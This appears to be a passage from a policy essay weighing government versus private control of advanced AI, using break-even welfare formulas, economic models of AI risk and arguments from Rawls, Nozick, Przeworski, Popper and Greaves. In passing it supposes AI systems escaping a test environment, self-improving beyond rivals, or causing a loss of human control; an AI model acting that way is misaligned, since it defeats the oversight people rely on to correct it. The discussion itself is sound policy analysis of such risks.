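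In a national project with all seven safety features, the testers' warning goes to the board, the auditors and the risk team at once, and the board can forbid any use of the model. The government then tells China that it has paused, offers evidence if it can, and proposes a treaty. This could be the fastest of the four responses if the president wants to stop, but the worst if the president wants the weapon, because the president could replace the board's members before the public knew what they had objected to.

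Allies in Belfield's partnership would probably also learn of the test results, and could protest or publish the results. But the model would be on American computers under American guard, and if the allies withheld chips, they would mainly delay the next model.

In the consortium, the United States would need the consent of at least five other founders to deploy the model. It might still be able to train a more capable version, because further training is not on Forethought's list of decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. To prevent that, the consortium's safety policy, which does need a two-thirds majority, would have to require a halt to training. Otherwise the other founders' last resort would be to shut down the data centres, but by then their own hospitals and businesses might depend on the AI running there.

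## When would later benefits outweigh early harms?

Government control might make people worse off for some years, through slower innovation, censorship or even war, and better off after that. Whether the later benefits outweigh the early harms depends on how large and likely the benefits are, how long they last, and how much they count compared with harm today. Nobody knows these numbers, but a simple calculation shows which of them matter most.

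### A break-even rule

Suppose an average year of life under the private route is worth 100, and government control lowers the value of each of the first *T* years by *h*. After that, there is a probability *p* that control has permanently raised the value of each year by *b*, perhaps because a careful project avoided a disaster. There is also a probability *q* that it has permanently lowered the value of each year by *l*, perhaps because officials never gave up their power. Otherwise the two routes end up equally good.

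People often give less weight to benefits the longer they have to wait for them. With a discount rate *r* of 3%, a benefit 23 years from now counts about half as much as the same benefit today. The early harm then adds up to *h*(1 − *e*^(−*rT*))/*r*, and the expected later effect to (*pb* − *ql*)*e*^(−*rT*)/*r*. Control pays off if the later effect is larger, which happens when

*pb − ql > h(e^(rT) − 1)*.

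The left side is the expected yearly effect after the early period. The right side is the yearly gain needed to offset the early harm when later gains are discounted.

In a made-up example, control lowers welfare by 4 units a year for ten years. From then on, it has a 60% chance of raising welfare by 3 units a year and a 10% chance of lowering it by 10 units a year. The expected gain is 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 units a year, so the later benefits outweigh the early harms only if the discount rate is below about 1.8%. Even without discounting, the expected gains would take until year 60 to make up for the 40 units lost in the first ten years.

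The early harm has to include dangers that may never happen. A 5% chance of a war that halved welfare until year ten would account for 2.5 of the 4. The 2.5 would be too low, because people killed in the war would also lose all their later years.

### Why lock-in matters so much

If the chance of a lasting loss rises from 10% to 20%, the left side falls to −0.2. Control then does harm in the early years and, on average, in every later year too. It is therefore a net harm at any discount rate above zero, and people who care more about the future should favor it less.

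| Chance of a lasting loss | Expected effect per year after year ten | Control pays off if the discount rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.8% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 20% | −0.2 | Never |

The turning point in this example is 18%. If the lasting loss were 50 a year instead of 10, which may be more realistic for a permanent dictatorship, the turning point would be 3.6%. Bryan Caplan's guesses at the probability of lasting totalitarian rule ranged from 0.1% to 25%, so they fall on both sides of 3.6%.

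A loss that people can undo is much less serious. Suppose a bad regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. Even if the chance of such a regime is 20%, the benefits of control outweigh its harms at discount rates below about 1.9%. In this example, being able to end a bad regime eventually helps about as much as halving the chance of a permanent one.

The gains also have to last. If good and bad results both had a 2% chance of ending each year, the later effects in the original example would add up to 0.8 × 50 = 40. That would only equal the early loss, so the later benefits of control would not outweigh it at any discount rate above zero.

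Extinction is the most extreme kind of lock-in because it removes the full 100 a year. If control lowers the chance of extinction in year ten by one percentage point, it adds 1 to the left side, which brings the −0.2 in the last row of the table back to 0.8. But if a hurried state project raised the chance by one point, the 0.8 in the original example would become −0.2. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than one point, so two people who agree about everything else can easily reach opposite conclusions.

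### If everyone who might ever live counts

The extinction term far outweighs the others for people who care as much about future generations as about their own. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for settling space quickly. Our group of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

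Yet this argument favors safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom therefore concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since that is one percent of a billion years. By the same reasoning, a government that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point could justify holding AI back for 10,000 years.

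Someone who accepts this argument can ignore the early harm *h*, but still has to decide whether government control would prevent more lasting disasters than it caused. A permanent dictatorship could be one such disaster, because Bostrom's "existential risk" includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential.

The conclusion also depends heavily on discounting. At a rate of 1% a year, a constant level of welfare lasting forever is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify about one year of delay instead of ten million.

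### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Most governments do not make decisions on the scale of galaxies. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Their calculation for the United States has five steps:

1. A set of precautions costs at most $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
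2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today, well above the cost.

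About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions would be worth paying for even if future generations did not matter. The weakest step is the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive from evidence about each precaution.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much government control would have to reduce risk. If control cost the United States 1% of its output for ten years, or roughly $3 trillion, it would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by almost half a percentage point for the benefits to outweigh the cost at these cautious values. It would also have to do better than cheaper measures. Shulman and Thornley allow only about $10 billion of the $400 billion for AI safety and governance, and a government could spend that while leaving the companies in private hands.

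*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) similarly finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even when it gives no weight to future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

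The discount rate still matters. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%, and that the White House office that reviews regulations asks for 3% and 7%. All of these are above the 1.8% in the original example, so an agency following its usual rules would reject control there. But these rates partly reflect the return that money could earn elsewhere, and nobody can invest freedom or health and get more of it back later, so a lower rate is easier to defend for welfare than for money.

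### If only people now alive count

Someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to worry about delay as well as safety, because people could die waiting for cures that AI might have provided. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

Without superintelligence, people have an average of about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages about 40 years. This does not make a 97% risk acceptable, because few people would bet their lives on a coin toss even to double their remaining years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the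 break-even risk would fall to 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m* be today's yearly death rate (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*(m − n)/(m + k)*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
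|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing, and the wait can be short if it works quickly.

Under the formula, a government with the power to delay AGI could do better or worse than a private race, depending on how long it waited. Suppose AGI is ready today, the risk is 50%, and it falls by 10% a year. Companies that launched at once would give people an average of 700 more years of life. A government that waited 9.4 years would give them about 910, but one that waited 30 years would give them only about 670, because more than half of the people now alive would have died before the launch.

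Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan would often be to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A leading company could pause on its own, but only until a competitor caught up. A government could make the pause last longer, but Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security might move the work into the military, that leaders might use AI to seize power, and that a temporary ban might never end.

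A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, because each new group of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom worries more about this if one actor dominates AI, as a state monopoly would.

Bostrom says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. It considers only existing people, as its title states, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads it as an argument for hurrying, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances even though, at 58, he has less time to wait than most people.

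### How much extra income is worth

Bostrom's results depend mostly on people living longer. If AI mainly makes people richer, the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money stops improving their lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies this question.

Economists describe the effect with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people already are. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite income would add a limited amount of welfare.

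In Jones's first model, AI raises income by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's spending. Because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk, it is worth continuing until a year of life is valued at ten times a year's spending. If *γ* is 1, this takes 40 years, over which income rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If *γ* is 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, with income up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If *γ* is 3, the acceptable total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should not start, whatever the value of *γ*.

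A second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | Income grows by 10% a year | Income becomes infinite at once | Income grows by 10% a year and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, better health justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Health gains also reverse the effect of discounting. With *γ* at 2 and infinite income, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives then add much more to total welfare.

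These differences can reverse the ranking of the state and private routes. Suppose the private route brings 10% annual growth and a 10% risk of extinction, while the state route brings 5% growth and a 2% risk. Without advanced AI, growth is 2%, with no such risk. In Jones's second model, these assumptions give the following expected welfare.

| Assumption | No advanced AI | Private route | State route |
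|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* is 1 | 100 | **141** | 119 |
| *γ* is 2 | 100 | 95 | **101** |
| *γ* is 2, and AI halves the death rate on both routes | 100 | 127 | **136** |

Someone who thinks extra income keeps its value should choose company control of advanced AI, despite the greater danger. If they think it loses value quickly, they should choose government control, and would prefer no advanced AI to company control unless the AI also lengthened people's lives. The comparison assumes that government control is safer, and it leaves out the possibility of permanent dictatorship.

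### Whether slower means safer

The extra time gained through government control is useful only if someone uses it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) separates the danger of running today's models, which builds up every month, from the danger of building stronger ones, which comes with each advance. Slowing down spreads the advances over more months, so the total danger rises if nobody does extra safety research in that time.

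Gan then considers a regulator that promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI to roughly 1% a month and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In one scenario, safety research must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety, and development can last at most 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

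A developer could preserve later benefits by doing only safety research at first. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the developer can later follow its original schedule with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over the full five years.

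That trade-off would be well worth making on almost any view, but the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The plan also doesn't require a state project, since a regulator could impose it on private companies if it could check how they used their computers.

Other models partly support a role for government, but not delay for its own sake. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more companies makes them put more into speed and less into safety. Merging companies, or having a cautious public developer enter the race, can improve welfare under some conditions. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting growth is also risky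 when dangerous technologies already exist. Growth can bring better defences, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero. A government that slowed everything equally could therefore make people poorer and less safe.

### Whose welfare, and for how long

The number of years counted can matter more than the discount rate. The table uses the original example, in which state control does worse than the private route by 4 a year for ten years. It adds up the yearly differences without discounting, so a positive total favours state control.

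| Years that count | 10% chance of a lasting loss | 20% chance of a lasting loss | 10% chance of a lasting loss, and one point less extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| 40 | −16 | −46 | +14 |
| 100 | +32 | −58 | +122 |
| 1,000 | +752 | −238 | +1,742 |

A politician who looks ahead ten years should prefer the private route in every column. So should someone with 40 years to live, unless government control also reduces the risk of extinction. People who count effects over a century or more should prefer government control if the chance of a lasting loss is 10%, but the private route if it is 20% and extinction risk stays the same. Caring about future generations therefore gives no general reason to support government control.

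The answer also depends on which countries count. Suppose only Americans share the later gain, as they would under a national dividend, while everyone shares the early harm and the risk of a lasting loss. The expected later effect is still 0.8 a year for Americans, but it is −1 for everyone else. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the world average is about −0.9. A project could then pass an American cost-benefit test while making the world as a whole worse off, whatever the discount rate.

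Averages can hide differences within a country too. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, defines the value of AI to a country as the benefits that remain over time after subtracting losses from accidents and disruption. A country that adopts AI later but manages it better could therefore overtake one that hurried. Jackson deliberately leaves out who receives the benefits and whether one generation bears losses for another's benefit. Both matter here because poor people gain more from extra income, and old or sick people may not live to see the results of a long delay.

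Whoever controls AI may also put their own survival first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, warns that selfish actors who want to stay alive have reason to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. In Bostrom's formula, if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, a person with 40 years left to live should launch once the risk falls to 19%, while a leader with ten years left should launch at 48%. Heads of government are often older than the heads of AI companies, so a leader with personal control of a government project might hurry more than citizens would want.

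## Is it right to accept early harms for the sake of later benefits?

People may abandon a plan after suffering its early harms but before receiving its later benefits, even if the benefits would have outweighed the harms. The political scientist Adam Przeworski saw this as a serious obstacle for democratic socialists. He described it in *Material Interests, Class Compromise, and the Transition to Socialism* (1980) and developed the argument in *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985). He assumed that socialism would eventually make workers better off, and asked whether workers who cared about their living standards would choose to move to it.

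### The valley of transition

Przeworski thought workers would probably not choose socialism if the transition first made them worse off. The version of his essay in Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986) includes a diagram of two hills. The lower hill represents the best life workers can have under capitalism, the higher one represents socialism, and the valley between them represents the losses workers have to go through to get there.

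The valley exists because private owners supply most investment and stop investing when they expect to lose their profits. They may stop even before the new government takes office. Before Italy's 1976 election, one industrialist admitted that "our money is already in Switzerland". The people who take over the factories also have to learn to run them by trial and error. As output and employment fall, voters turn against the government. The economist Oskar Lange recommended nationalizing industry all at once to avoid a crisis, but Przeworski thought speed would not prevent a panic that began before the election. A government could still cross the valley by ignoring the voters, but it would then be a dictatorship.

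A government that planned to take over AI companies would face a similar problem. Investors might sell their shares and researchers might move abroad before Congress passed a law. The new project would then need time to learn the companies' work, while users waited for better models. In the earlier break-even example, government control lowers welfare for ten years, which would include five House elections. If the project's supporters had a 60% chance of keeping the House in each election, their chance of keeping it through all five would be only 8%. If their opponents ended the project after five years, people would have lost 20 units of welfare without getting any of the later benefits.

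Safety is also hard to campaign on, because voters see the higher taxes and slower product releases but not the disaster that a project prevents.

The early losses of a transition matter less to people who are already badly off. In Przeworski's diagram, workers whose lives are already as bad as the bottom of the valley have nothing to lose by starting the transition. Mass unemployment or a terrible AI accident could therefore make a government takeover much easier to accept. But Przeworski warned that a transition can deepen a crisis even when conditions were already getting worse.

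Voters do not always reverse policies that hurt them at first. Poland introduced sweeping market reforms in 1990, and output fell sharply for two years. In 1993 voters replaced the reformers with a coalition led by former communists, but the new government kept most of the reforms, and the economy grew quickly. British voters accepted food rationing during the Second World War, but resentment of continued rationing helped the Conservatives return to power in 1951. A democracy can endure early harms for later benefits, especially when the danger is obvious, but its leaders cannot count on much patience once the danger seems to have passed.

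### Harming some people to benefit others

Even a government that could keep its voters' support might be wrong to ask for the sacrifice. A person who has a painful operation suffers now and benefits later, but when a society delays a new medicine, one patient may die and someone else may be saved. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total welfare, treats these cases alike and so ignores the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no larger being called society suffers the loss and enjoys the gain, so a government that sacrifices one person for others is simply using that person.

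The people an AI project harms early on may also have had no say in it. For example, a preventive war might kill people in Taiwan or China, who, unlike Americans, could not vote for the project. Nor can the future people who benefit compensate those who suffered for them.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that the private route also endangers people without their consent. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has agreed to the risk of a loss of control. If both routes endanger people without their consent, the lack of consent alone is not a reason to prefer one of them.

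In some cases nobody has to be sacrificed. Suppose delaying advanced AI raises everyone's risk of dying in the next decade by one percentage point, because medicines arrive later, but lowers their risk of dying in an AI disaster by two points. Everyone is safer, and could reasonably agree to the delay in advance. But waiting longer for medicines might raise a cancer patient's risk of dying by 20 points, and that patient would be sacrificed for other people's safety. A government could reduce the unfairness by letting medical research continue during the delay.

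Neither philosopher ruled out every sacrifice. Rawls thought each generation should save enough for the next to establish and keep just institutions, but need not make later generations rich. On that view, people might have to accept some hardship to stop AI from destroying democracy, but not to give their descendants the resources of more galaxies. Nozick left open whether a government may violate rights to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction would surely qualify, so his objection is weakest when government control is meant to prevent extinction, which is what its supporters care about most.

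### When only the harm is certain

Isaiah Berlin objected that people who accept a sacrifice for a distant ideal can be sure only of the sacrifice. *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes Berlin's best-known version, in which the promised omelette never appears: "The eggs are broken, and the habit of breaking them grows". Berlin was commenting on the nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should be like statues holding up a floor for others to dance on one day.

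A consequentialist can answer that people often accept a certain loss for an uncertain benefit. Homeowners pay for fire insurance every year, though most never have a fire. But insurers can estimate the risk from records of thousands of fires, and no such records exist for superintelligence, so leaders can choose almost any probability that justifies what they already want to do. Berlin's remark about habit also applies, because officials who have censored research once in an emergency may find it easier to do so again when the danger is smaller.

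Berlin allowed that short-term sacrifices, and even coercion, might be justified if people's situation was desperate enough. His objection is therefore strongest against plans that justify present harm by the trillions of people who might live in other galaxies, and much weaker against a two-year halt to prevent an attack on hospitals that experts expect within months.

Berlin also argued that good things can conflict, which complicates the break-even calculation. In a late message to the twenty-first century, reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), he argued that more planning may mean less spontaneity and more knowledge may mean less happiness. A single welfare score hides such conflicts. Two people might agree that government control would bring better health and less freedom but disagree about the total because they have no common measure for the two, and more data about AI would not settle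 that disagreement.

### Plans that are too large to correct

Karl Popper worried more about whether the leaders of a large plan could discover their mistakes than about the plan's goal. In a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski (2022) posted as *Karl Popper on rewrites*, he contrasted rebuilding a whole society with what he called piecemeal engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time.

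Rebuilding a society causes years of inconvenience, so its leaders have to ignore many complaints, and they miss the ones that would have shown the plan was failing. After great sacrifices, people become attached to the plan, and powerful interests come to depend on it. The original leaders may die before they finish, and their successors may want something else. Piecemeal reformers instead attack the worst existing evils, which the people who suffer from them can easily identify. If a new kind of health insurance works badly, the government can change it without starting again.

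On this argument, a secret national AI project would be particularly dangerous because it would silence critics and few outsiders could compare its results with what the government promised. A rule that delayed one type of model would be easier to judge and repeal.

Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, accepts much of the case against central planning. In one of his examples, Soviet planners judged success by the amount of material used, and factories responded by making chandeliers so heavy that they threatened to fall from the ceiling. A state AI project that rewarded managers for the number of safety tests they ran could fail in the same way, because managers could run thousands of easy ones.

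But Alexander thinks Popper left out a third possibility: tackling a group of connected problems together without rebuilding everything. Changing one policy at a time can leave a society stuck where any single change makes things worse, even though several changes together would make them better. A government may therefore have to change several policies at once to cross Przeworski's valley. For instance, licences for AI models alone might push work abroad, and chip controls alone might provoke a rival, but the two combined with a treaty might work.

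The most serious problem with Popper's method is that it only works if people survive their mistakes. A government can learn from a bad tax, but not from a loss of control over AI that killed everyone. Piecemeal reform still works for most AI policy, where errors are small. But for a few decisions, such as whether to let AI systems improve themselves without supervision, people may need to be cautious before they have any experience to learn from.

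### A wartime takeover

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons draws on Rawls to ask whether a step towards a better society is morally permissible, politically possible and likely to succeed. A successful step must leave society better placed to become fully just, so a smaller gain today may be preferable to a larger one that prevents further progress. A temporary setback can also be acceptable if it is morally permissible and actually makes later progress towards full justice possible.

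Suppose that after a serious AI accident, the president declares an emergency, takes over the leading companies and moves their researchers to guarded sites. The takeover might be permissible if the danger were real and near, Congress had approved the takeover, and the government compensated the owners. It would be much harder to defend forcing researchers to work there, jailing critics of the project, or exposing other countries to a war when licences could have dealt with the danger.

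It would probably be politically possible to start, because frightened voters often support strong measures. Finishing would be harder, for Przeworski's reasons.

The takeover is most likely to fail the test of success. The government would have to protect the model weights, keep the best researchers, find a way to control the AI, avoid provoking an attack, and give up its powers afterwards. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of achieving all five would be about 33%. A government that achieved the first four but kept its powers might prevent a disaster and still leave the country less just than before.

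The United States has returned an industry to its private owners after an emergency. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, during the First World War. The following March, Congress passed a law that guaranteed the owners compensation and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty's ratification. Rail unions wanted the government to keep them, but the companies got them back on 1 March 1920.

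The return of the railroads is good evidence that a democracy can end a wartime takeover, especially if it sets the terms at the start. But controlling trains did not help the government read citizens' messages or win elections, as controlling advanced AI might, so officials had less to lose by returning them. Other emergency powers have lasted much longer. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis.

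### When nobody can foresee the effects

Simmons's test requires people to judge what is likely to succeed, but they may be unable to judge the long-run effects of AI policy. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem. In one, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which can change who has a child with whom, and even whether a dictator is born a century later. But refusing to help her could have the same effects. There is no reason to expect them more from one choice than the other, so they cancel out when people compare the expected results.

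Greaves thinks a more complex kind of cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to expect an action to have much better long-run effects than the alternative, different reasons to expect much worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children may also change the size of the population, which could have good or bad consequences, and the arguments on the two sides are too different to cancel out.

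Government control of AI fits this description. It may give researchers time to make AI safe, and it may help one ruler stay in power forever. In the earlier example, the expected later effect is negative if the chance of a lasting loss is above 18%. If the evidence is compatible with any chance from 5% to 30%, the expected effect ranges from a gain of 1.3 units a year to a loss of 1.2.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing when several sets of probabilities are reasonable.

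| Rule | What it implies here |
|---|---|
| A choice is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate | Both routes are permissible |
| A choice is permissible only if no alternative is better on any reasonable estimate | Neither route is permissible |
| A choice is definitely permissible if no reasonable estimate ranks an alternative above it, definitely impermissible if every estimate does, and otherwise neither | It is indeterminate whether either route is permissible |

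Because the reasonable estimates disagree about which route is better, none of the rules tells a government which one to take.

Greaves doubts how serious the problem is, because decisions about going to war or raising taxes have the same structure, and people make them without feeling paralysed. Simon Friederich (2025) replies with the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive effects, which a small change in circumstances would have prevented, and effects that would have happened anyway. A licensing law's influence on the culture of the year 3000 is very sensitive, but its influence on who can stop a training run next year is much less so, and a government can reason about it more reliably.

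### The value of being able to turn back

People who expect to learn more have a reason to choose steps they can reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this can justify leaving land undeveloped even when developing it looks slightly better on average, because the owner can still develop it later but cannot undo a change such as flooding a valley.

Suppose a government takeover of AI companies is equally likely to go well, with a gain of 60 compared with leaving them in private hands, or badly, with a loss of 100. A permanent takeover then loses 20 on average. Now suppose the law authorizing the takeover expires after two years, when everyone can see how it is going and a bad takeover has lost only 20. If Congress renews the law only when the takeover is going well, the average result is a gain of 20. This assumes that officials give up control when the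 law expires, which they may refuse to do.

| Chance that officials give up a failing takeover | Average result compared with the private route |
|---|---|
| 100% | +20 |
| 75% | +10 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | −10 |
| 0% | −20 |

An expiry date is therefore only as effective as the institutions that enforce it. It is stronger if the powers lapse unless Congress votes to keep them. The Iran emergency shows the weakness of letting a president renew the powers alone and veto an attempt by Congress to end them.

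Government control and private development can both involve steps that are hard to undo. A single company can publish model weights that nobody can recall, or build a system that nobody can control. A government that can halt development can prevent this, and can lift the halt later. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, ended after 19 days. But a government that merges the companies may find it very hard to separate them again, because rival teams would have broken up and the people in charge would have a strong interest in keeping their positions. Private development leaves more people able to object, sue or offer an alternative if one group makes a mistake.

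The case for reversible steps therefore supports letting the state stop a few dangerous projects but not run all of them. The state could block technical steps that nobody can undo, while private development would help protect against irreversible political steps. This works only if any halt also applies to the government's own laboratories. If officials stopped companies while a military project continued, the government would keep options that it had denied to others.

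A halt cannot be fully undone either. People who die waiting for a delayed treatment cannot be brought back, and a rival that keeps working may gain a lead that no later decision can remove. The argument for waiting is strongest when a short delay would reveal a lot, such as whether a new model can escape its test environment, and weakest when officials cannot say what they expect to learn.

The private route also keeps power divided only while several companies have AI of similar capability. If one company's AI began to improve itself and left the others far behind, its managers might soon be as hard to remove as a dictator. A government might then have to intervene to keep power divided, and it would have to act while it was still stronger than the company.
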